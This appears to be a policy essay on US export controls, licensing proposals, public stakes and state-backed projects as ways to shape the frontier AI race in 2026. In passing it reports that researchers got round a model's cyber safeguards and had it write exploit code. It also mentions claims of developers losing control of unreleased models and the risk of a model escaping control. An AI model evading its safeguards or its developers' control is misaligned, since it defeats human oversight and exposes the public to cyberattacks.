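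On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both versions from everyone but kept its older models available.

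Formally, the Commerce Department had required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models or transferring them to a foreign national inside the United States, with civil and criminal penalties for doing so without one. In his letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The department relied on a power in the 2018 Export Control Reform Act that one expert said it had never used before. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because customers normally use an AI model remotely without receiving a copy.

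A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, but any such approval lasted three days.

A report from researchers at Amazon changed officials' minds. The researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including one of OpenAI's, could find the same vulnerabilities. A senior official gave Fox Business a different account, blaming the company's unwillingness to address the government's concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

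Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

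OpenAI released GPT-5.6 under government restrictions on 26 June. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected that it might have to release it in stages. Instead, the government asked OpenAI to start with about 20 companies and approved each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It released the model publicly on 9 July, after more testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office.

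### Dean Ball's argument, and the official reply

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that a programme the government called voluntary had become an involuntary licensing system. His post, which carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views, appeared while both companies' models were still restricted. His main complaint was that nobody knew how to get a licence. The administration had no safety standard, so it could not tell developers what would make a release acceptable. Ball also doubted that the public would ever see any standard, because the order classified the tests.

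Ball also doubted that the government could write a good one soon. According to Ball, officials had dismissed CAISI's new head within days of hiring him, and CAISI's staff had reportedly spent much of the period under a stop-work order. He still thought the administration was right to worry about catastrophic risks, and he wanted clear rules.

*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", but a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies decided when and how widely to release their models, and that any tests or meetings were voluntary.

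That describes the executive order accurately, but it is less convincing as an account of what happened. The restriction on Anthropic carried criminal penalties and rested on a different law, so section 3(c) did not prevent it. OpenAI received only a request, but it came two weeks after the government forced a competitor to withdraw its best model. OpenAI could reasonably have expected trouble if it refused.

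Ball was too pessimistic, though, in predicting that officials would refuse every general release until they had a standard they trusted. Both models were on general sale by 9 July, several weeks before the classified tests were due. But officials seem to have decided each case through negotiation, which supports his complaint about unknown requirements. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that they privately admitted fears about cyberattacks had driven them to improvise.

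This system gave neither developer a secure position, because permission applied to a particular model, officials could withdraw it, and neither company knew what it had to do to keep it. A developer has little reason to slow down to protect such an insecure position.

### What happened to competition

The restrictions affected both companies at nearly the same time, so neither had much chance to get ahead. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. OpenAI did not release GPT-5.6 until 14 days into that period, and at first only about 20 companies could use it. Fable 5 was then on general sale for eight days before GPT-5.6 was.

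Some Anthropic customers may have moved to OpenAI's older models in June, but Anthropic's older models were still available, so it was easy to stay and wait. By July customers had a real choice between GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. Some reviewers considered the two comparable, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026), while one investor who had tried both found Fable better at almost every task. None of this shows how many customers switched.

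The government may have accidentally reduced the value of being first. Anthropic first released Fable 5 to the public 17 days before OpenAI began the limited release of its model. Once the restrictions ended, the two models reached the general public only eight days apart. A regulator that regularly released competing models close together might slow the race by making it less valuable to finish early, but only if developers could predict the timing, which they could not do in June.

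There is little sign that rivals delayed any release other than GPT-5.6. Elon Musk's company was about to launch Grok 4.5 in early July. Anthropic itself introduced another model, Claude Sonnet 5, around the time Fable 5 returned, according to its *Newsroom*.

The export restriction did not prohibit training either. It may have interfered with research, because Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's newest model. But on 1 September, 12 weeks after the original launch, the company released an improved version, Fable 5.1, to the public and a version called Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If the episode slowed Anthropic's research, the delay was too short to be noticeable.

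A lasting change in the frontier capability trend would be hard to see in any case. The best publicly available model was somewhat weaker for the 19 days that Fable 5 was withdrawn, but the company did not become less capable. Companies plan training runs months in advance, and both companies expected the restrictions to end soon, so they had no reason to change their plans. A permanent approval system could affect how much investors spend on new models, or whether small developers try to build them, but four weeks of improvised restrictions can't show either effect.

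A permanent system could matter because, according to Ball's post, developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. If a model earned $1 billion a month for four months, until a rival released something better, losing 19 days would cost its developer about $630 million, or 16 per cent of those earnings.

But the loss is large only if the government delays one company more than another, or if foreign and open-weight competitors escape the delay. If the rival's next model is also 19 days late, the first developer still gets its four months, just later. Equal delays would therefore do little to reduce the reward for winning the race.

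Permanently limiting the number of customers would have a bigger effect. Ball points out that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred approved companies. The limit would reduce potential revenue, so it could slow the race if developers are competing mainly for sales. It would also leave the most powerful technology with the government and a few large companies, which Ball considers one of the more likely routes to a bad future.

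### Why approving releases leaves an internal race

Before a model goes on sale, its developer can use it to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. If the government controls only public release, the developer can continue this work while waiting for approval.

Suppose a developer takes four months to build each new model and needs the previous model to build it. With no rules, the third model would be ready after 12 months. The figures below compare a two-month wait for release approval with a two-month wait before the developer can use a new model to build the next.

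| | Wait before public release | Wait before use in research |
|---|---|---|
| First model finished | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| Second model finished | Month 8 | Month 10 |
| Third model finished | Month 12 | Month 16 |
| Third model available to the public | Month 14 | Month 16 |

With release approval, the public gets every model two months late, but the developer's own progress does not slow down. Delays before the developer can use a model for research add up from one model to the next, though in practice they would not add up in full, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

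Release approval could even speed up internal research a little. While a developer waited for approval, it could do research with the computing power it had set aside for the model's customers, say 15 per cent of its total. But the delay would also reduce revenue, leaving less money for the next training run. Over a few weeks the extra computing power probably matters more, since developers raise money well in advance, but over several years the lost revenue could matter more.

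Approval addresses dangers that come from the public having a model, such as criminal use, which worried officials in June. But it does little about the dangers of training and using powerful models inside a company. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations complained that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for independent examination of models before internal as well as public use.

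OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a federal framework the company proposed on the day of the executive order, says that tests triggered by a release may not show governments how capabilities are changing. It recommends regular outside assessments that would also cover powerful models used internally and progress towards AI that improves itself. Assessors would report their findings to the government, which could then decide whether it needed stronger rules. This would make the internal race more visible, but a developer could continue at the same speed during and after an assessment.

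### The designs before Congress

Over the summer, the heads of the three best-known developers all called for outside testing of frontier models before release. Axios compares the institutions they proposed. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases as soon as it was set up. Hassabis preferred a body funded by the industry and supervised by the government, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become compulsory. Altman suggested an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

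Members of Congress were already working on their own versions. The House bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. That draft applied its strictest rules to companies that developed the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These companies would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

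Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks, explains that the bill would license the organisations that check developers' work. The government could revoke an organisation's licence if its assessments proved unreliable. Developers would not need a licence to train a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the bill would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Fathom wanted the bill to give officials more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe was imminent.

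In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask for proof of those steps and send auditors to test models, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but had not decided how much power to give it.

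| Design | Who could stop a model | What they could stop, and at which stage | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The federal government | Deployment of a dangerous model | None, though a planned revision adds disclosure and audits of self-improvement |
| Senate draft | The federal government, though the developer could challenge the decision in court | Release of a model that officials consider unsafe | None reported |
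| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., if the Commerce Department asks | Release or use of a model that imminently threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None reported |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody, because CAISI could only evaluate models and recommend changes | No power to stop a release, but the most capable models would need an evaluation before going public | None, though developers would share measurements of self-improvement |

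OpenAI's evaluation might not delay a release for long. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. An underfunded agency would therefore delay models less than a well-funded one.

Anthropic's draft would make the events of June much harder to repeat. The Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that a model posed an imminent threat involving a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers found only minor vulnerabilities, which would fall far short of that standard. The draft would also bar every other agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times.

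The requirement for an imminent threat is a poor fit for a capability race. A judge can assess whether an existing model might soon help someone make a weapon. But the danger from racing comes largely from models that developers have not yet built, and they could build those models without any single step threatening 50 people in the near future. By the time a model met the test, its developer might already have used it to build a stronger one.

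Congress had passed none of these designs by early December. The Senate talks stalled in September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and perhaps a House vote on a wider AI package in December. Instead, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's blueprint was never a bill. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes Anthropic's text as an early, private draft.

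Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Cruz has said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. By Lau and colleagues' figures, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Legislation also moves slowly compared with AI, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). For now, the government depends on voluntary cooperation and older laws such as the one it used in June.

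### Constitutional limits

The constitutional objection to licensing most likely to succeed is based on free speech. American courts are deeply suspicious of "prior restraint", which means requiring the government's permission before publishing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that a censor must decide quickly and, to stop a film, must itself go to court and prove its case.

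If releasing an AI model counts as speech, Anthropic's draft comes closest to meeting those conditions, because the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a release. The Senate version might let officials block a model first, so the developer would have to sue to release it. That is faster in an emergency but easier to challenge in court.

It is unsettled whether a model is speech. In 1999, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel ruled against the government's system of requiring an export licence to publish encryption code. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so it never became binding precedent. Programmers write code partly for other people to read, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Selling access to a model through a website may look even less like publishing.

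A developer could also argue that it did not get fair notice. The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government takes away property, although officials can sometimes act first in an emergency and hold a hearing afterwards. Anthropic says that the letter it received on 12 June took effect immediately and gave no details of the security concern. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export law from most ordinary judicial review, so a developer would probably have to challenge one on constitutional grounds or show that the department had exceeded its powers. The experts' doubts about remote access could help show the latter. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the government lifted the restriction less than three weeks later.

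Limits on training may be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than limits on release. A company that trains a model in its own data centre is not yet communicating with anyone, so the government can argue that it is regulating a dangerous activity rather than a publication. The developer could reply that training is a necessary step towards publishing, just as a newspaper needs a printing press. A court would probably view a rule covering every large training run more favourably than one that let officials choose which companies could train.

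## Public money, government shares and guarantees

Public money could make a developer less dependent on investors and customers, which government approval of models does not do. A developer that can pay its bills without selling its next model can wait. But the money could also speed up the race by funding faster development. The effect depends on what the government agrees to fund and who decides how fast the developer works.

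### Why developers keep selling new models

Anthropic's finances show the pressure in detail. On 26 October 2026 it published its prospectus, the document American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. News organisations had seen a confidential draft in September.

Anthropic's largest obligations are for computing power, which the company must book years before it knows how much customers will use, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The public version of the filing leaves out the total, so estimates differ.

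| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yeni Şafak | At least $417bn | Rent for chips and servers that Anthropic has agreed to since late 2025 and owes whatever happens to its business |
| Reuters, from the draft | At least $518bn | Expected spending over a decade |
| The New York Times | Up to $807bn | All agreements, including conditional ones |

Reuters found that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's computing commitments, or about $414 billion, either can't be cancelled or must be paid regardless of how much it uses, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

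Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Revenue would have to grow by about half to cover the deals, even before staff costs.

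Customers have made no matching promise. Most pay by usage, and the five largest provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of a recent quarter's revenue, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The draft prospectus called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to remain competitive (The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*).

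That 80 per cent probably overstates what Anthropic would lose by pausing. Customers tend to move to the newest version, but many would have stayed with the old one if there had been nothing newer. They would leave, though, if a rival had something better. If every developer paused, revenue from existing models might hold up fairly well, so the financial pressure not to pause is mostly pressure to keep up with rivals.

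The contracts also make research cheap to continue, because a developer that owes rent on its chips saves nothing by leaving them idle. It could use them to serve more customers instead of doing research. Anthropic says demand exceeds its computing power, yet in the first half of 2026 it spent only $2.4 billion of its $8.9 billion computing bill on serving customers, who brought in $16.3 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and internal use. Using some of those chips to serve customers would presumably have raised income immediately, so Anthropic evidently thought the next models mattered more.

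Anthropic does not appear to be short of money, however. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and had just made a small operating profit, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Sacra gives an operating loss of $567 million for the following quarter. In November, Anthropic completed its sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic (2026)), or about $94 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that the company can easily meet its commitments if its revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand is close to its limit.

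Anthropic could therefore probably afford to pause for several months, but not to fall behind permanently. OpenAI seems less able to afford a pause, since its losses have grown and it has put off selling shares until next year.

Anthropic's new shareholders can't use their votes to make the company move faster. The founders hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the ordinary votes, and a trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors can still affect the company through the price they will pay for new shares, and the prospectus warns them that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a sign that Anthropic won't slow down alone and that its plan depends on using AI to build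 better AI. Public money could replace the investors, but it wouldn't remove any other reasons the founders have to stay ahead.

### When a rescue encourages speed

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Because of it, a promise of public support that would otherwise slow a capability race can speed it up.

Suppose a developer owes $100 billion next year for computing power. If it works slowly, it will earn $90 billion and fail, because nobody will lend it the other $10 billion. If it hurries, it has a 70 per cent chance of earning $130 billion from a better model and a 30 per cent chance of earning $60 billion. Surviving the year is worth another $100 billion to its owners.

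| Public support | Value to owners of going slowly | Expected value of going fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $91bn |
| Covers a shortfall only if the developer went slowly | $100bn | $91bn |
| Covers any shortfall | $100bn | $121bn |

Without support, the developer has to hurry because caution would bankrupt it. Support given only for caution removes that pressure and makes going slowly the better choice. If the government instead covers any shortfall, the owners keep the gains if hurrying succeeds and stay in business if it fails, so the developer hurries again. The two kinds of support cost the government nearly the same amount, $10 billion for the first and an expected $12 billion for the second.

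The version of state backing that restrains racing requires the government to let a developer fail if it has rushed and lost. That promise would be hard to keep if hospitals, banks and the armed forces depended on the developer's models.

A guarantee can also give a developer more money to spend. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds have a credit rating one notch below investment grade, and its riskier debt trades at a yield of about 8.5 per cent. If a federal guarantee lowered that to 5 per cent, Anthropic could borrow $170 billion for the same yearly interest as $100 billion at the higher rate. Its lenders would also have less reason to check how it spent the money, just as insured depositors have less reason to check what their bank does with theirs.

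No American developer has a government guarantee. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips, then withdrew the remark. Altman said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks ruled out a bailout, saying that the US had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. A promise not to bail out developers is more believable when there are five of them than when there are two, so a licensing system that kept out new developers could create an implied guarantee even if the government never offered one.

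### Who would control the pace under the 2026 proposals

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5 per cent of its shares. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) put the stake's value at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation. Altman had first raised the idea of a government stake in early 2025. He wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to give up equal stakes and a public fund to hold them all. The model was Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, according to *OpenAI seeks to hand Trump administration a 5% stake under new proposal* (The News International).

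OpenAI would still need investors under its offer, because it would be giving shares away and the reports mention no public money in return. The company might gain political protection, which could matter because the government had just held back its next model.

The plan would probably need an act of Congress, and a source told reporters that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake (Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*). Congress has not passed such an act, and the White House Accord does not cover shares.

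A 5 per cent government stake in an AI company seems too small to make the government much keener on faster growth, which is a common worry about public shareholdings. The government already takes 21 per cent of a company's taxable profits. The stake would raise its share of each extra dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25, if the company paid out everything that was left. A 50 per cent stake would raise it to about 60 cents. Trump has called public stakes in AI companies "a beautiful thing" and said in May that he should have asked for more of Intel, the chip maker in which the government bought 10 per cent in 2025.

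Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed requiring companies to hand over a stake of that size. The proposal has not become law. It would give the public far more of the profits, but its effect on a race would depend on whether the shares also gave the government control.

Owning equal parts of every developer could weaken the contest between them. An owner of all of them gains nothing when one takes customers from another, and it suffers if any of them causes a disaster. Gan's model can show how much this might matter if w is the weight that each developer gives to a dollar earned by a rival, compared with a dollar of its own. The hurdle for another month of delay then becomes

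V = [Nr + (1 − w)κ(N − 1)π] / [1 + w(N − 1)]

The numerator falls because winning the prize from a rival is worth less, and the denominator rises because the developer takes into account some of the danger to its rivals. This is an extrapolation from Gan's formula, using the main scenario's values.

| Weight on a rival's dollar | Hurdle per month |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% |
| 0.05 | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.25% |
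| 1 | 0.25% |

At a weight of 0.5, the hurdle is a little below the level at which Gan finds a 33 per cent probability of catastrophe. At a weight of 1, the hurdle is the same as under a common rule.

Researchers dispute whether shared owners soften competition. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that airline fares were 3 to 7 per cent higher because the same investment funds owned shares in competing airlines. Later studies of the same industry found little or no effect.

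Managers whom the government can't replace also have no particular reason to adopt its priorities. At Anthropic, half of the ordinary shares would carry only about 25 per cent of the votes, because the founders' special share carries more than half. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints its board. A law that transferred half of the shares to the government without changing these arrangements would give it a great deal of money but little say over the pace of AI development.

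In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) proposes that a separate fund hold small government stakes in AI developers, with few or no votes, and he rules out any automatic rescue. He fears that a state acting as shareholder, customer and regulator at once would go easy on companies it partly owned, or use its shares to influence what their models tell people. These are sensible protections against favouritism, but they also prevent the government from using its shares to slow a developer down, so any limit on speed would have to come from ordinary law.

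*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, proposes full public ownership, but only if the two companies fail commercially. Their research would go to public bodies like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress. Their computing operations would be run like a water or electricity company, with regulated charges. Investors and executives would get no generous payout, and researchers' pay would move towards civil service levels.

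Of the three proposals, this one gives the government the most direct control over speed. Schneier and Sanders want the government to decide how many resources go into training by weighing the costs and benefits to the public, so that companies would no longer conduct rival training runs to impress investors. But two public laboratories could still compete. The United States founded its second nuclear weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952 partly to compete with its first, Los Alamos. Merging the developers into a single programme would be a further step.

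| Proposal | Who would control the pace | Would the state gain from faster growth? | State of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 5% stake | The companies | A little more than it already does through tax | Early talks, according to reports in July |
| Senator Sanders's 50% stake | The companies, unless the shares came with control | Yes, by much more | Not law |
| Schneier and Sanders's national laboratories | Congress and public agencies | Not through a share price, though it might want better models for other reasons | An essay, and its condition has not come about |

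When Schneier and Sanders posted their essay in August, they could point to falling technology shares and doubts that AI companies would ever make a lasting profit. Three months later, investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The successful share sale makes a rescue less likely for now, though it doesn't show that the business will last.

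A reader of the essay objected that if the companies failed, someone would buy their assets. That could happen, and if a surviving rival bought a failed developer's chips and hired its researchers, the race would have one fewer competitor, but the survivor might move faster than before.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Two American mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had something close to a fixed status with public backing. Congress created Fannie Mae in 1938 and Freddie Mac in 1970 to make home loans easier to get, and both eventually had private shareholders. They bought mortgages from lenders, bundled them into securities and promised to pay investors if the borrowers did not.

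No other company could get a federal charter like those held by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their securities carried a notice that the government did not guarantee them, but investors assumed it would step in, so the two companies could borrow unusually cheaply. In 1996 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that this advantage and their other federal privileges were worth about $6.5 billion in 1995, with roughly two thirds going to home buyers and the rest to the companies.

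Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac pursued growth despite their secure position. In 1999 Fannie Mae's chief executive, Franklin Raines, promised to double earnings per share within five years, and much of his pay came to depend on meeting that goal. The rules also let the companies grow with little capital, requiring only 45 cents to absorb losses on every $100 of mortgages they guaranteed.

For a long time, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were stricter about the loans they guaranteed than about their own growth. Then Wall Street banks began bundling riskier mortgages and took much of their business. In June 2005 Fannie Mae's managers considered whether to stay the course or "meet the market where the market is". Over the next two years, both companies took on many more risky loans as house prices peaked. By the end of 2007 they owned or guaranteed $75 of mortgages for every dollar of capital. The government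 took control of both in September 2008.

In January 2011, the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, concluded that the two companies "contributed to the crisis, but were not a primary cause". It found that they had followed Wall Street into risky lending because they wanted to regain market share, satisfy investors and keep executives' pay high. The government also required that a certain share of the loans they financed go to people on lower incomes, but the majority thought these targets had contributed only marginally.

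One of the commissioners, Peter Wallison, argued in a separate dissent that the crisis would not have happened without government housing policy, and that the targets had pushed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into lowering their standards. By his count, about half of all American mortgages in 2008 were subprime or otherwise weak, and government bodies or companies following government requirements were responsible for most of them. Three other dissenters blamed a worldwide credit bubble. They thought the two companies had contributed significantly to the crisis but had not caused it alone.

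The majority has the better evidence on how bad the loans were. Wallison's count included many loans that performed much better than Wall Street's. Among borrowers with similarly low credit scores, 6.2 per cent of the two companies' loans were seriously overdue at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3 per cent of the loans other firms had bundled. The timing also suggests that lost business was a strong motive. But the government was raising its targets in the same years, so the two causes are hard to separate completely.

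For AI, the two accounts differ on who would want a backed developer to grow. The majority held that mainly shareholders and managers wanted growth, while Wallison held that the government did, and a government could just as easily ask an AI developer to stay ahead of China. On either account, the case suggests that public backing slows a company only if it comes with a firm limit on growth and the government keeps to that limit while outsiders are taking the company's customers.

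The rescue also shows why refusing to protect shareholders may not be enough. Shareholders in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lost nearly everything, but the companies' lenders got their money back. Because the lenders had expected to be repaid, they had lent cheaply for years without insisting on caution. Schneier and Sanders would not compensate investors, but a public laboratory that took over Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google would protect those two suppliers in much the same way. If suppliers expected this protection, they could offer a risky developer more computing power than they otherwise would.

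### China's division of AI between companies

In November 2017 China's Ministry of Science and Technology chose four companies, each to lead national work in a different field of AI. It added SenseTime, for image recognition, in 2018 and ten more companies in 2019. According to Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), one advantage of being chosen was an assurance that state-owned companies would not compete with the firm. In principle, this arrangement appears to reserve a field for each developer.

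However, the fields were never exclusive. The chosen companies had to open their technology to others, and start-ups such as Pony.ai competed with Baidu in self-driving cars. Three of the ten companies the ministry added in 2019 (Yitu, Megvii and Hikvision) worked on images or video, as SenseTime did.

Large language models then gave all these companies a reason to build the same product. A single model can discuss a medical scan, write software and answer drivers' questions, so a company that stayed in its assigned field would have risked losing that field to a general model built elsewhere. The first four companies all launched large language models within about six months in 2023.

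| Company | Field assigned in 2017 | First public chatbot | Response to the price war of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Self-driving cars | Ernie Bot, March 2023 | Made two models free |
| Alibaba | City management | Tongyi Qianwen, April 2023 | Cut the price of one model by 97% |
| iFlytek | Speech | Spark, May 2023 | Made a small model free |
| Tencent | Medical imaging | Hunyuan, September 2023 | Made a small model free |

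Companies that the ministry had not chosen also entered, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and start-ups such as Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu. China required companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, but this worked like an open permit and did little to limit the number of competitors. The internet regulator had registered 117 services by March 2024 and 302 by the end of the year. Most were far from the frontier, so the totals overstate the number of serious rivals.

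The price war began on 6 May 2024, when DeepSeek, a newcomer that belonged to the owners of a hedge fund, offered a new model for 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens of input. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes. ByteDance undercut it on 15 May with a price of 0.8 yuan. On 21 May Alibaba lowered one of its prices from 20 yuan to 0.5, and Baidu made two models free. Tencent and iFlytek followed on 22 May. All four original champions were now competing for the same customers, in response to two companies that had no official field.

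There is little sign that the price war slowed the capability race, though it could have done so by leaving companies with less to spend on research. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding. The next month Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years.

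China's government wanted its companies to move faster, and its 2017 plan aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The case therefore can't show what would happen if a government assigned fields to companies to slow them down. It does suggest that dividing an industry prevents companies from competing only while their products remain different and the government stops them and newcomers from entering fields assigned to others. An American plan that gave medicine to one developer and software to another would face the same problem, because each would want a better general model to serve its own customers.

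## One state-backed project, and the race between countries

A government could merge the country's AI developers into a single project, which it would own outright or run jointly with companies, instead of dividing the industry between them. This is the most complete form of fixed status, because no other domestic developer could overtake the project.

A single state-backed project might still move quickly. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

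### What a merger changes at home

Gan's formula gives a hurdle of 0.25 per cent a month when there is only one developer, the same as under a common rule. The project has no rival to beat to the prize and takes into account all the danger to its own stake, but it could still ignore harm to the public.

If three equal developers merged, the project would also start with three times as much computing power as each had alone. At the growth rate in Gan's model, a single developer would need about nine and a half months to reach that level. The project could use the extra power to develop AI faster or to do more safety research.

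Its staff could also share all their findings with one another and still keep them from foreign rivals, provided that the project's security held.

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) think a single project could be easier to protect because spies would have fewer places to attack. But it would also hold more secrets in one place, and a large government programme might convince a foreign state that those secrets were worth stealing. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

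Strict security would probably slow research. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which proposes a US-led allied partnership, Haydn Belfield writes that keeping out a foreign state could require staff to hold security clearances, get permission to attend conferences abroad, and work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. He expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research. He treats this as a drawback, but a government that wanted to slow the race might accept it if foreign rivals were not close behind.

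### Who would control a single project

Hadshar and Davidson consider it very unclear whether one Western project would be better than several. In a summary published by the research organisation Forethought, they tentatively guess that it would be worse because it would concentrate power. With several developers, customers and staff can leave a company that abuses its position, and the government can regulate it from outside. After a merger, customers and staff would have no other developer to move to, and the government would be supervising its own project.

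Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the extreme possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI improved itself quickly enough.

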